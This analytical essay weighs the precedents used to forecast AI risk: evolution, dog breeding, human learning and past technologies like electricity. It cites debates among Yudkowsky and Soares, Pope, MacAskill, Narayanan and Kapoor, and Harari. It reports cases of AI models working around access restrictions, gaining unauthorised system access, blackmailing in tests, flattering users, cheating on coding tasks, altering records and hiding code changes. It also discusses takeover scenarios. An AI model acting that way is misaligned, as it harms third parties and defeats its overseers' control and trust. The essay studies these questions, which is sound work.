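Anyone who gives up all precedents has to give up the comforting ones along with the alarming ones. A person who drops evolution because nothing resembles AI can't go on to say that society has coped with every earlier technology. Nor can a person who dismisses the history of technology on that ground then cite what humans did to less intelligent animals. (Someone who relies on the essayist's argument about evidence may keep both as weak evidence, but neither will count for much.)

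Someone who rejects every precedent can easily rely on one without noticing. They might conclude that, with no evidence of danger left, AI will probably turn out fine. That conclusion probably comes from the thought that new technologies usually turn out fine, which is a precedent. The opposite conclusion, that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe, may be a good rule for deciding what to build, but it isn't a forecast of how AI will turn out.

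Someone who rejects every precedent can still use direct evidence and reason step by step about how something would happen. The engineer could say that a firm has to buy the software, connect it to its records, retrain its staff and redesign its work, and then estimate how long each step takes. But if she estimates a year for retraining, that is presumably because it took about a year when firms last did it. She can defend the estimate well by saying that the staff haven't changed even if the software has, but she is then accepting that some precedents apply. Few forecasts about AI concern AI alone, and the parts about managers, governments and power stations still rely on how those have behaved before.

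### Today's models as a precedent

The essayist's two wars also show a limit of direct evidence. Evidence about the Russo-Ukrainian war is direct evidence about that war but only a precedent for the next one. Similarly, tests of today's AI models are direct evidence about those models. Anyone who uses them to predict stronger systems is arguing from precedent and has to assume that future models will resemble today's in the ways that matter.

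Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, did things nobody intended while staff were testing or using it. For example, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases had minimal impact in the real world. A reader could infer that future models will cause similarly minor trouble, or that they will keep working around restrictions and do more harm as they get better at it. The cases fit both predictions, which rest on different assumptions about what will change as models become more capable.

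The tests also change. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations. That makes the tests safer but less like the conditions in which people use Claude.

Even for a single model, behaviour in a test is only a precedent for behaviour outside the test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on more serious incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and said that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Newer models misbehaved this way less often in a simulation of one incident, but the company was cautious about how far that result would carry over to the real world.

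Inference from one generation of models to the next can also mislead in either direction. The Jerusalem Post reports that in tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios. Projecting that figure onto later models would have overestimated blackmail, since a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes substantial progress on those tests. But it would also have been wrong to conclude that the problem was over, because the same post describes other failures, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to some code.

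Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how much can be learned about stronger models from weaker ones. They gave 17 models extra training on various sets of examples, some flawed, and recorded whether each model became more prone to failures such as deception or flattery. They then asked AI forecasters to predict the results for the five most capable models. A forecaster's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared as riskier than one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

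Without precedents, three leading AI models scored between 0.57 and 0.64. When Chen and colleagues showed them how weaker models had turned out after training on the same examples, their scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, and adding more than about seven didn't help. So weaker models were a useful precedent here, though they left plenty of room for error.

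The researchers' own system did better, at 0.80, without seeing any model's results on the examples it assessed. An AI read the examples and judged how strongly they would push a model towards misbehaviour, which is closer to reasoning about a mechanism. But the researchers used weaker models' results on other sets of examples to decide how much weight to give each judgement, so the system also depended on precedents.

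Chen and colleagues also found that a closer fit to weak models could make predictions about strong ones worse. Some more flexible statistical methods scored up to 0.95 on weaker models, against 0.92 for the simple method they chose. On the stronger models, the flexible methods scored between 0.74 and 0.77, while the simple one scored 0.79. The experiment covered only one kind of training, on small sets of examples, and used multiple-choice questions to detect the failures. The gap between these models and ones far more capable than people is also much larger than any gap in the experiment.

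### "Future systems will be different"

An objector can also dismiss evidence from today's models by saying that future systems will be different. Without further argument, this proves too much. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that models are rapidly becoming more capable and that they are also becoming better aligned, meaning roughly that they behave more as people intend. (It adds that the improvement in alignment isn't enough for the higher stakes.) Someone might expect superintelligence soon because the capability trend will continue, but dismiss the alignment trend because future systems will be different. The same reason would then apply to the capability trend. An optimist who trusts the alignment trend but dismisses the capability trend makes the same mistake.

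Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives reasons for treating the two differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. People can still read what a current model did, tell whether it misbehaved, and use what they find to correct it. They won't be able to do this reliably with a system smarter than they are. He also expects developers to do much more training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward a system for gathering money and influence. On this account, capability could keep rising after people can no longer check the results, so one trend could continue even if the other stops.

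His view also changes with evidence, unlike the belief that *But AI is Different* describes. He once gave a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned merely by learning to predict text. After developers spent years building much larger models without seeing such misalignment, he lowered his estimate to 1 to 5%.

Hubinger's covering principle might be that people can learn little about models whose behaviour they can't check by studying models whose behaviour they can. He wants researchers to study "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned to test remedies, and he suspects that they will provide the best evidence for the safety of future training methods. But researchers can check these models too, since they put the misalignment there themselves, so the principle as stated would rule them out as evidence.

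The objector can narrow his claim to the particular features that worry him and that ordinary current models lack, such as skill at hiding bad intentions or long training in pursuing goals. Researchers can try to build those features into a model organism, so that the objection to ordinary models no longer applies. How much we can learn from it about a future system depends on whether they have built in the right features.

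## The objection that AI is trained, not evolved

Most critics of the comparison between AI and human evolution reject evolution as a precedent but keep a more favorable one, such as dogs or children. Their usual objection is that AI is trained, not evolved. This objection has a simple version and several more careful ones, which rule out different precedents.

### The evolution argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, starts with the example of squirrels. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to pass on its genes would have needed a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before they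 could have had one. Natural selection could therefore produce an urge much more easily than a plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human tastes arose in the same way. Sweet food used to be nourishing, so people who liked it left more children. Now that people can make almost any food they want, the tastiest is bad for them. People also eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, and have sex with contraception.

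In another supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone queued. They also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar for a million of next year's babies to each carry one of their chromosomes, with the parents' consent. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares count the offer as equal to having 21,739 children, but a child gets only 23 of a parent's 46 chromosomes, so the true figure is about twice that. At $10,000, only 30% would accept. They advise against taking the poll very seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers are an unusual group and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

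In their view, AI developers now play the part of natural selection. Training strengthens whatever inside the system scores well, rather than giving it goals that developers wrote, and many different goals might score well. An AI trained to paint a barn red could end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the difference shows only when the AI has other options.

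The argument has four lines:

1. Natural selection favoured humans for one thing, which was leaving descendants.
2. It produced people who want many other things, and who pursue them at the expense of leaving descendants when technology allows it.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
4. So a trained AI will probably want things other than what its training rewarded.

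"AI is trained, not evolved" challenges the third line.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Some people conclude from this argument only that a trained mind's goals can differ from what its training rewarded. *IABIED Book Review*, a review on LessWrong, describes a 2022 experiment that supports this weak conclusion. Researchers rewarded an AI playing the video game CoinRun for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Since this AI was trained and not evolved, no difference between training and evolution can refute the weak conclusion.

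Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it, and they expect a superintelligence with such preferences to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Most of the dispute is about this conclusion.

The human example supports it less clearly. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that plentiful sugar made people obese, which harms their fertility, so sucralose arguably brings them closer to what natural selection favoured. Nobody has killed dolphins to make more of it, either. The reviewer complains that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". There are also more than eight billion people, which doesn't look like failure by the standard of natural selection.

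A defender can answer that the mismatch will keep growing. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist called Doomimir argues that people who could move their minds onto computers would have no reason to keep their DNA. That may be right, but it is a forecast about humans and would need its own evidence before anyone could use it as a precedent for AI.

### Testing the bare objection

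The simplest general principle behind "AI is trained, not evolved" is that we can learn nothing about what an AI will want from any mind that evolved. This rules out humans as precedents, as the objector intended. It also rules out dogs, which breeders produced by further selection on evolved animals, and children, who learn with evolved brains. If the principle instead excludes every mind that AI training didn't produce, it still rules out dogs and children, and leaves only AI systems as precedents.

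An optimist who relies entirely on how today's chatbots behave can consistently make this objection, though she still has to defend the step from today's models to stronger ones. But if she also argues that dogs turned out well, or that children usually absorb the values they grow up with, the objection alone proves too much, because it would rule out those analogies too. A pessimist who dismisses the dog analogy because nobody breeds AI has the same problem if he argues from evolution.

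The optimist therefore has to say which feature of training makes evolution a poor guide. Critics have mainly suggested three differences: training adjusts the mind directly, developers choose what it learns from, and training produces a single mind.

### Adjusting every weight

A large AI model contains billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer gives the model a batch of examples and measures its error, *L*. A method called gradient descent then calculates, for each weight *w*, how the error would change if *w* were slightly larger, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

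*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. Every weight gets its own correction from every batch.

Natural selection can't directly adjust the connections in a brain in this way. It only makes some genes more common than others, and the genes then influence how brains grow. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, says the human genome is 3 billion DNA bases long. Each base is one of four chemicals, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

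Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, conclude that "you do get what you train for". They argue that natural selection could shape motives only coarsely, whereas an AI's behaviour should follow its training much more closely. They prefer human learning as a precedent because, like AI training, it works directly on the connections that produce behaviour. For example, a person who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

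The covering principle here is that we can learn little about an AI's goals from a process that doesn't adjust a mind's connections directly. Barnett and colleagues can accept this principle and still use human learning as evidence, because learning changes the brain's connections, even though nobody knows the exact rule. They couldn't also use dog breeding, because a breeder chooses between animals and has no more access to their brains than natural selection does.

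### Choosing the examples and the rewards

Developers decide what text a model learns from, which tasks it attempts and which answers earn a reward, whereas nobody chose these things for early humans. AI researcher Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* uses this difference. Yudkowsky had cited the human love of ice cream as something natural selection never optimised for. Pope replied that early humans had no ice cream, so natural selection could not act against the desire for it. Developers, however, can penalise an AI's unwanted behaviour when they see it.

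Breeders have much of this power too. They decide which dogs reproduce and where the dogs live, and they can watch how the dogs behave. Parents have less of it. They choose some of what a child sees and can praise or scold, but they can't choose what the child's brain finds rewarding. Many people enjoy cruel jokes or getting away with a lie, whatever their parents intended.

If the principle is that we can learn little about AI from minds whose rewards nobody chose, then evidence from breeding still counts, but evidence from human learning doesn't. A critic could soften the principle to exclude only minds that learned from examples nobody chose. Evidence from upbringing would then count, since the people in a child's culture choose much of what the child hears. But the softer principle would no longer support Pope's reply about ice cream, which depends on penalties.

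### One mind or a recipe for many

A training run produces the model that people then use, whereas natural selection produces genomes, from which each animal grows a new brain that has to do its own learning. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also from 2023, Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, assuming two updates a second for 20 years. Natural selection then makes one small change to how common various genes are, and whatever the brain learned is lost when it dies unless it has passed into the culture.

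Pope infers that modern people are not a good example of a trained mind that goes wrong in a new environment. Modern people have new brains that learned in modern conditions, and someone who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. In AI terms, early and modern humans are two separate training runs, so it is not surprising that they turned out differently.

This objection is a good reason to doubt that evolution shows how a single AI would change after training. But part of the comparison still holds, because in both environments the same inborn rewards guided learning and produced people who care about things other than their genes.

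*IABIED Book Review* replies that a common way of training chatbots also has two levels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reviewer likens the reward model to the inborn rewards that genes provide, and the chatbot's training to a lifetime of learning. The likeness is only partial, because the chatbot has already learned much from human text and this training still adjusts its weights directly. Developers who dislike the result can also change the reward model and retrain the chatbot without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

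A critic who rejects evolution as an analogy for AI training because evolution shapes genomes must also reject dog breeding, which changes genomes and leaves each puppy to learn for itself. The critic can still accept the analogy to human learning, which happens within one mind.

### The three differences together

The table applies the three principles in their strictest form.

| Precedent | Does not adjust the mind directly | Nobody chose the rewards | Shapes a genome, not a single mind |
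|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | falls | falls | falls |
| Selective breeding | falls | stands | falls |
| Human learning within a lifetime | stands | falls | stands |

A critic can reject evolution as a precedent on any one of these principles and still have another precedent left. Using them all rules out every precedent in the table, because the principle about direct adjustment excludes breeding and the one about chosen rewards excludes human learning. It is tempting to use them all, since a longer list of differences looks more convincing.

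The critic can avoid this by claiming only that each difference weakens a precedent. All three precedents then still count as some evidence, though natural selection is probably weakened the most. Counting the entries in its row doesn't show by how much, because the left and right columns are identical partly for the same reason, which is that natural selection works through genes and so can't reach individual connections. A critic who discounts evolution once for being coarse and again for working on genomes may therefore be counting one fault twice. The two differences don't always occur together, however. A programmer could change a network's weights at random and keep the changes that help, which would shape a mind without a genome but also without calculating any corrections.

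### Pope and the exploding cars

Pope's essay on the "sharp left turn" has a better covering principle than any of these. The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable in many fields at once, while the methods that kept them under control stop working. People who predict this often cite the sudden rise of human civilisation.

Pope attributes that rise to culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns reaches the next, he calculates, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than natural selection does. On his account, the rise came when humans found a way to keep more of what each generation learned. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning for each small improvement and then delete what was learned, so he sees no similar gain available to AI.

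His general principle is that a precedent is no evidence that AI will produce the same result if we know what mechanism produced that result and AI development lacks that mechanism. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it fits them with landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode.

The principle passes the test because it doesn't rule out human learning, the precedent Pope prefers, which he thinks works by a mechanism close to AI training. He also allows that AI could improve very quickly by another route, such as AI systems doing AI research, and says we should study that route directly.

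But the principle works only where someone has found the right mechanism. Pope also applies it to goals, arguing that natural selection's two levels explain why humans don't simply want to spread their genes, so the mismatch is not evidence about AI. This argument is weaker. The AI in CoinRun had no genome and still learned the wrong goal, because running to the end of the game level and running to the coin earned the same reward. Two levels may have made the human mismatch worse, but a mismatch can arise without them.

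### Dogs, and differences that strengthen an inference

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to selective breeding rather than to human learning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that if careful and friendly people bred humans for friendliness, the results would probably stay friendly even with abilities well beyond those of present humans. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong essay of January 2026, develops the idea. Developers, like breeders, choose the conditions in which they select, so the essayist thinks we should judge dogs by how well they suit people rather than by how many descendants they leave.

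By that standard, dogs did fairly well. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower stress hormone levels and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essayist doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might replace us with better owners.

The essay then lists ways in which AI training differs from breeding. Breeders have to wait for a useful variation to turn up, whereas gradient descent corrects every weight. A dog's genome has no room for an idea like "what people want from a companion", whereas a language model can learn that idea and training can tie it to behaviour. For example, a model can learn to recognise that a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to question it gently. (The essayist grants that a model may understand what people want without caring about it.)

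The essayist rejects evolution as a precedent because it differs from AI training. Dogs differ from it too, but the essayist keeps them because those differences are supposed to make the conclusion stronger. Without that reason, keeping dogs could be the mistake the test is designed to catch. Suppose a hiker reached a mountain hut in three hours in thick fog, and you plan to take the same path tomorrow in sunshine. The better weather gives you more reason to expect to arrive within three hours. A difference strengthens an inference when the precedent reached the result without some help that the new case will have, as long as the help matters for that result and no other difference outweighs it. For example, sunshine may not be enough to get you there in three hours if the first hiker was an Olympic runner.

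The essayist's general principle is roughly that shaping a mind more precisely makes it likelier to have the goals its makers intend. The same principle weakens the pessimistic inference from evolution, because the failure of an imprecise method is weaker evidence about a precise method than about another imprecise one. These two uses of the principle are consistent because the two precedents support opposite conclusions.

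So the critic also needs to record which way each difference shifts the conclusion. In an invented example, someone starts at even odds on the claim that AI will have roughly the goals its developers intend. Evidence from natural selection contributes −3 bits and evidence from breeding +2, so the odds are 2 to 1 against. If precision helps, natural selection might drop to −1.5 and breeding rise to +3, making the odds about 2.8 to 1 in favour. Discounting both equally could never reverse the balance, but the claim that precision helps is itself evidence and needs support.

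Yudkowsky and Soares think precision has the opposite effect on some of the traits we care about most. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly. Often the simplest way to make an animal seem like a good friend was to make it actually be one, because there were too few genes to specify how to lie in every situation. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for the simple solution. If they are right, the contributions in the example might become −4 and +1, which together give odds of 8 to 1 against.

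Both sides are partly right about precision. A more precise training method fits a mind more closely to its examples and rewards, which helps if the examples distinguish the goal developers want from the ones they don't. If the examples fail to do this, the method also fits the developers' mistakes more closely. Yudkowsky and Soares believe chatbots came to flatter users this way, because users had rewarded flattery along with help.

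Breeding can go wrong for the same reason. Doomimir mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop. They got bullies, which laid more partly by making their neighbours lay less. When researchers selected insects for small populations, hoping they would breed less, the insects ate one another's larvae. His opponent Simplicia answers that someone who had thought carefully about what the selection rewarded could have predicted this. Either way, the breeders needed a better rule for choosing hens, because a more precise method would have produced the bullies sooner.

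A pessimist can also point out that no dog has ever become more powerful than its owner. The general principle would be that we can learn little about a superintelligence from minds that never became far more powerful while they were being shaped. This excludes dogs and nearly all children but not human evolution, since humanity went from the savannah to cities and rockets. The principle therefore passes the test, and it is the pessimists' best reason for preferring evolution to the alternatives. But humanity gained this power over thousands of generations, each of which learned afresh, so Pope's doubt about treating it as one trained mind applies here too. The principle also implies that we can learn little from today's AI models, including from the misbehaviour that pessimists like to cite.

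### Whether the differences touch the moral

Doomimir, a fictional character whose lines Yudkowsky and Soares didn't write, accepts that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but doesn't think the differences are "relevant to the morals I draw". Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, where they expect any method of growing a superintelligence to run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. Evolution is then one example of a general point about optimisation, that you can't tell from a good score what a mind is trying to do. The story of the red barn illustrates the same point with an example that doesn't involve animals.

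This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the whole case for worry depends on evolution. But the general point most directly supports the weak conclusion. To reach the strong one, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that nearly all the goals an AI might acquire are bad for us and that training does little to favour the good ones. Doomimir suggests that a good future might require getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right. If training were no better than chance, the odds against that would be about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) to 1.

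*IABIED Book Review* reports the objection that counting possible bad goals proves too much. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point. By the same reasoning, a large neural network should fail on any example it hasn't seen. In practice networks often do well on new examples, because training tends to find simple patterns rather than picking at random from everything that fits. So we can conclude little from the number of possible bad goals until we know which goals training favours.

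A defender can narrow the argument by saying that networks do well on new examples that resemble their training examples, but a superintelligence would have options that none of those examples included. The objection about curves doesn't refute this, but the narrower argument depends on what happens when a mind's circumstances change, which we can't learn by counting.

The same issue lies behind two further replies on the book's website. In one, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human writing makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, but argue that the increase is too small. They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, especially if someone corrects their spelling, but still have no realistic chance of doing so. The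 comparison is persuasive only if the odds of good goals start out as low as the monkeys' odds, which critics deny.

The other reply is to people who prefer human learning as a precedent. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that we can't just "raise the AI like a child". People may wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe, probably because our ancestors used their own brains as models of other people's. An AI doesn't start with such a brain. Culture gave people their values by acting on human brains, and another species would have reacted differently to the same upbringing.

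Here the defenders cite a difference, so we can test them too. Their covering principle might be that we can learn little from any process whose results depended on the details of a particular brain. But the results of human evolution also depended on such details. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they cite evolution to show that the results are hard to predict, precisely because they depend on such details. That reply supports the claim of unpredictability, but to show that the results will be bad, they again need to know which goals training is likely to produce.

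### MacAskill's criticism

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, thought the comparison with evolution supported the weak conclusion that training doesn't automatically carry over to new conditions, but was a bad way to show how difficult alignment is. The most basic difference, in his view, was that evolution had no designer trying to produce creatures that would pursue reproduction in new environments, whereas AI developers will try to do the equivalent. He added that developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including some designed to trip it up, and shape it in fine detail. They also have limited tools for looking inside it, and they can train it not to want power, a desire that natural selection often favored.

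The proves-too-much test barely applies to this list. MacAskill presents the differences as reasons for less pessimism, and his criticism doesn't depend on dogs, children or any other precedent that those differences might undermine. The natural way to challenge him is to question how well the tools work.

One defender complained online that MacAskill had misstated the argument. On this reading, the book uses evolution only to show that the link between what a single training run rewards and what the AI ends up wanting is complicated. It adds that some complications are hard to spot and fix, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. The differences MacAskill points out mostly concern the wider process in which people inspect a model and change its training, so they bear on these added premises. The book does say that things would be different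 if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution.

Another reader replied that hardly anyone would read the book so narrowly, and that the book doesn't carefully explain what happens when developers examine their results and adjust. Even if the defender is right about the book, the correction makes evolution less important to its argument. If the strong conclusion depends on complications that stay hidden until it is too late, neither facts about natural selection nor its differences from training can settle whether that conclusion is true.

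In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and wants to try many ways of reducing it. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all present work, together with whatever advanced AI systems can contribute, will be insufficient. Some people who are more worried than he is grant that careful developers could train an AI to cope with new conditions but doubt that the companies will be careful enough, which is a disagreement about companies rather than evolution.

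### What evidence would bear on it

Most of these people agree about how natural selection and gradient descent work. They disagree mainly about whether the goals developers give an AI will hold once it has far more ability and options than it had in training.

Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI wants. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that really wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually coincide with helping would both behave well in typical cases. So they look at unusual cases, such as Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating at coding tasks.

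Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the pair's list is a recognisably human vice, so the list supports human-like drives better than alien ones. They also think the first argument could make anyone look sinister. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without some specific sign of it. This is another charge of proving too much, and it succeeds against anyone who treats good behaviour as no evidence at all. It is weaker against someone who asks only for tests in unusual conditions, because knowing other people and ourselves already tells us a great deal about colleagues. The vices' resemblance to human ones also doesn't settle much, since an AI that learned from human writing might misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its drives were.

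Researchers could learn more from experiments that vary the differences in the table. Simplicia predicts that an AI with detailed guidance on billions of examples will have fewer surprising goals than one that gets an occasional reward for success. Researchers could train similar models both ways and compare them in new conditions. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random during training helps the AI learn to go for the coin, which supports the optimists' point about chosen examples. But someone first had to realise that the coin's position mattered. It would be useful to know how often developers find an unintended goal without being told where to look.

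Researchers can also look for goals inside a model. Simplicia cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Researchers examined the network and found that it had learned a method for doing that arithmetic, so in this small case training had produced what its designers wanted. If they could identify a large model's goals in the same way, they would depend much less on comparisons with evolution, dogs or children.

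Until then, the best evidence is probably how well instilled goals hold up from one generation of models to the next, as each gains new abilities and more freedom to act. The strong conclusion becomes less likely if corrections keep working, and more likely if more capable models are found to have had unintended goals that earlier tests missed. The hardest case to test is an AI with overwhelming power, because researchers would have to give it that power or convince it that it had it, and a very capable AI might not be fooled.

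## The objection that past technologies were not agents

Human evolution is an alarming precedent for AI. The reassuring precedents are mostly earlier technologies, such as electricity and the printing press. People who distrust these comparisons usually reply that those technologies were tools, whereas AI is an agent.

### The reassuring argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known reassuring argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for well-established patterns to hold, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary.

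Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will change the economy over decades. They give the example of electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners had redesigned their factories and changed how they hired and trained workers. They see a similar gap between having AI and making much use of it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

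Their other main conclusion is that people can keep AI under control without a technical breakthrough. They list methods that already work in other fields, such as audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", giving each user or program access only to what its job requires. They also expect organisations to test AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

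In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their arguments for these two conclusions barely overlap, so a person can consistently accept one without the other. The objection about agents affects the two conclusions very differently.

### What an agent is

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is probably the objection's best-known advocate. In *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (The Nerve, 2026), a public conversation, he said that people usually compare AI with earlier technologies to play down its importance or its danger. He thinks AI is unlike the atom bomb or the printing press because "AIs are agents, not tools".

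Harari told Jiménez Barca (*Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026) that a tool is something in your hands that you fully control, while an agent is an entity that makes decisions. A knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but an AI weapon on a drone could decide which building to hit. Harari also emphasises invention, writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, that the printing press could copy the Bible but couldn't write new commentaries on it.

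"Makes decisions" is a loose definition of an agent, because a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. A better definition for the test is that an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and changes them when something gets in the way. A thermostat hardly does this, a program that trades shares does it a little, and a dog does it constantly.

Some people deny that AI is an agent in any sense. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls Harari's view erroneous and insists that AI is a tool. That position has become harder to maintain. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse…* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. The objection doesn't depend on Dots having aims of their own, because a system pursuing its user's goal may also work around a safeguard,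 as Claude did in the incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026.

According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Dots look a good deal like that. In July 2026, two months before OpenAI launched Dots, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended keeping the "normal technology" framework unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. That view is about people and organisations, so they can hold it even if AI is an agent.

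### Applying the difference to technologies

In its broadest form, the covering principle is that we can learn little about AI from any technology that wasn't an agent. This rules out electricity, the printing press, cars and the internet as precedents. It also rules out smartphones, so the engineer couldn't have used it against the economist without losing her own precedent again.

The objection also rules out nuclear weapons as a precedent, and Harari himself names them as a technology that was not an agent. This is awkward for many people who fear that AI will escape human control, because they cite nuclear weapons to show that rivals can cooperate against a common danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that everybody loses if AI takes over, just as everybody loses a nuclear war. Another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modelled on the nuclear stand-off,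 in which each side fears retaliation. Under it, states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from racing for dominance.

Whether these people are inconsistent depends, as always, on the conclusion at issue.

| Conclusion about AI | Precedent | How much it matters that the precedent was not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms will take decades to adapt | Electricity | Somewhat |
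| Rival states can agree on limits | Nuclear weapons | Little |
| Inspectors can verify a treaty | Nuclear weapons | Little |
| People can keep AI under control | All past technologies | A lot |

Agency matters most to whether people can control a technology. A safeguard on a tool has to withstand accidents and the tool's users, but a safeguard on an agent also has to withstand the agent itself. A low wall will always stop a runaway wheelbarrow, but a dog can look for the gate. So anyone who argues that people will control AI because they have always controlled their inventions has to answer Harari's objection.

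The objection has less effect on the economist's argument, though it has some. AI Futures Project argues that AI spreads unusually fast because it is so general and in some ways so like a person. A lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal, without waiting for the firm to install anything. The group cites a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. An agent might also do some of the adapting itself, such as moving a firm's records into a new system.

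An AI agent can't make a regulator approve a new system or two departments agree to merge. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide mentions air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Firms' early experience with agents also looks similar to their experience with past technologies. *The Great AI Cost Panic of 2026* (2026) quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who sees the backlash against the cost of AI agents as part of a normal adoption curve. An analyst told him that organisations spend too little on a new technology, then too much, and then cut back too far. Agency is therefore a reason to expect AI adoption to take fewer decades than electricity's did, but not a reason to dismiss the comparison.

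Whether a technology is an agent hardly matters for treaties, because a government that signs one is mainly worried about what another government will do. Deterrence also works on governments, since they decide whether to start a project. They can fear sabotage whether the project would produce a bomb or an AI agent. Inspectors need something they can find and count, and warheads are easy to count for reasons unrelated to their inability to make decisions.

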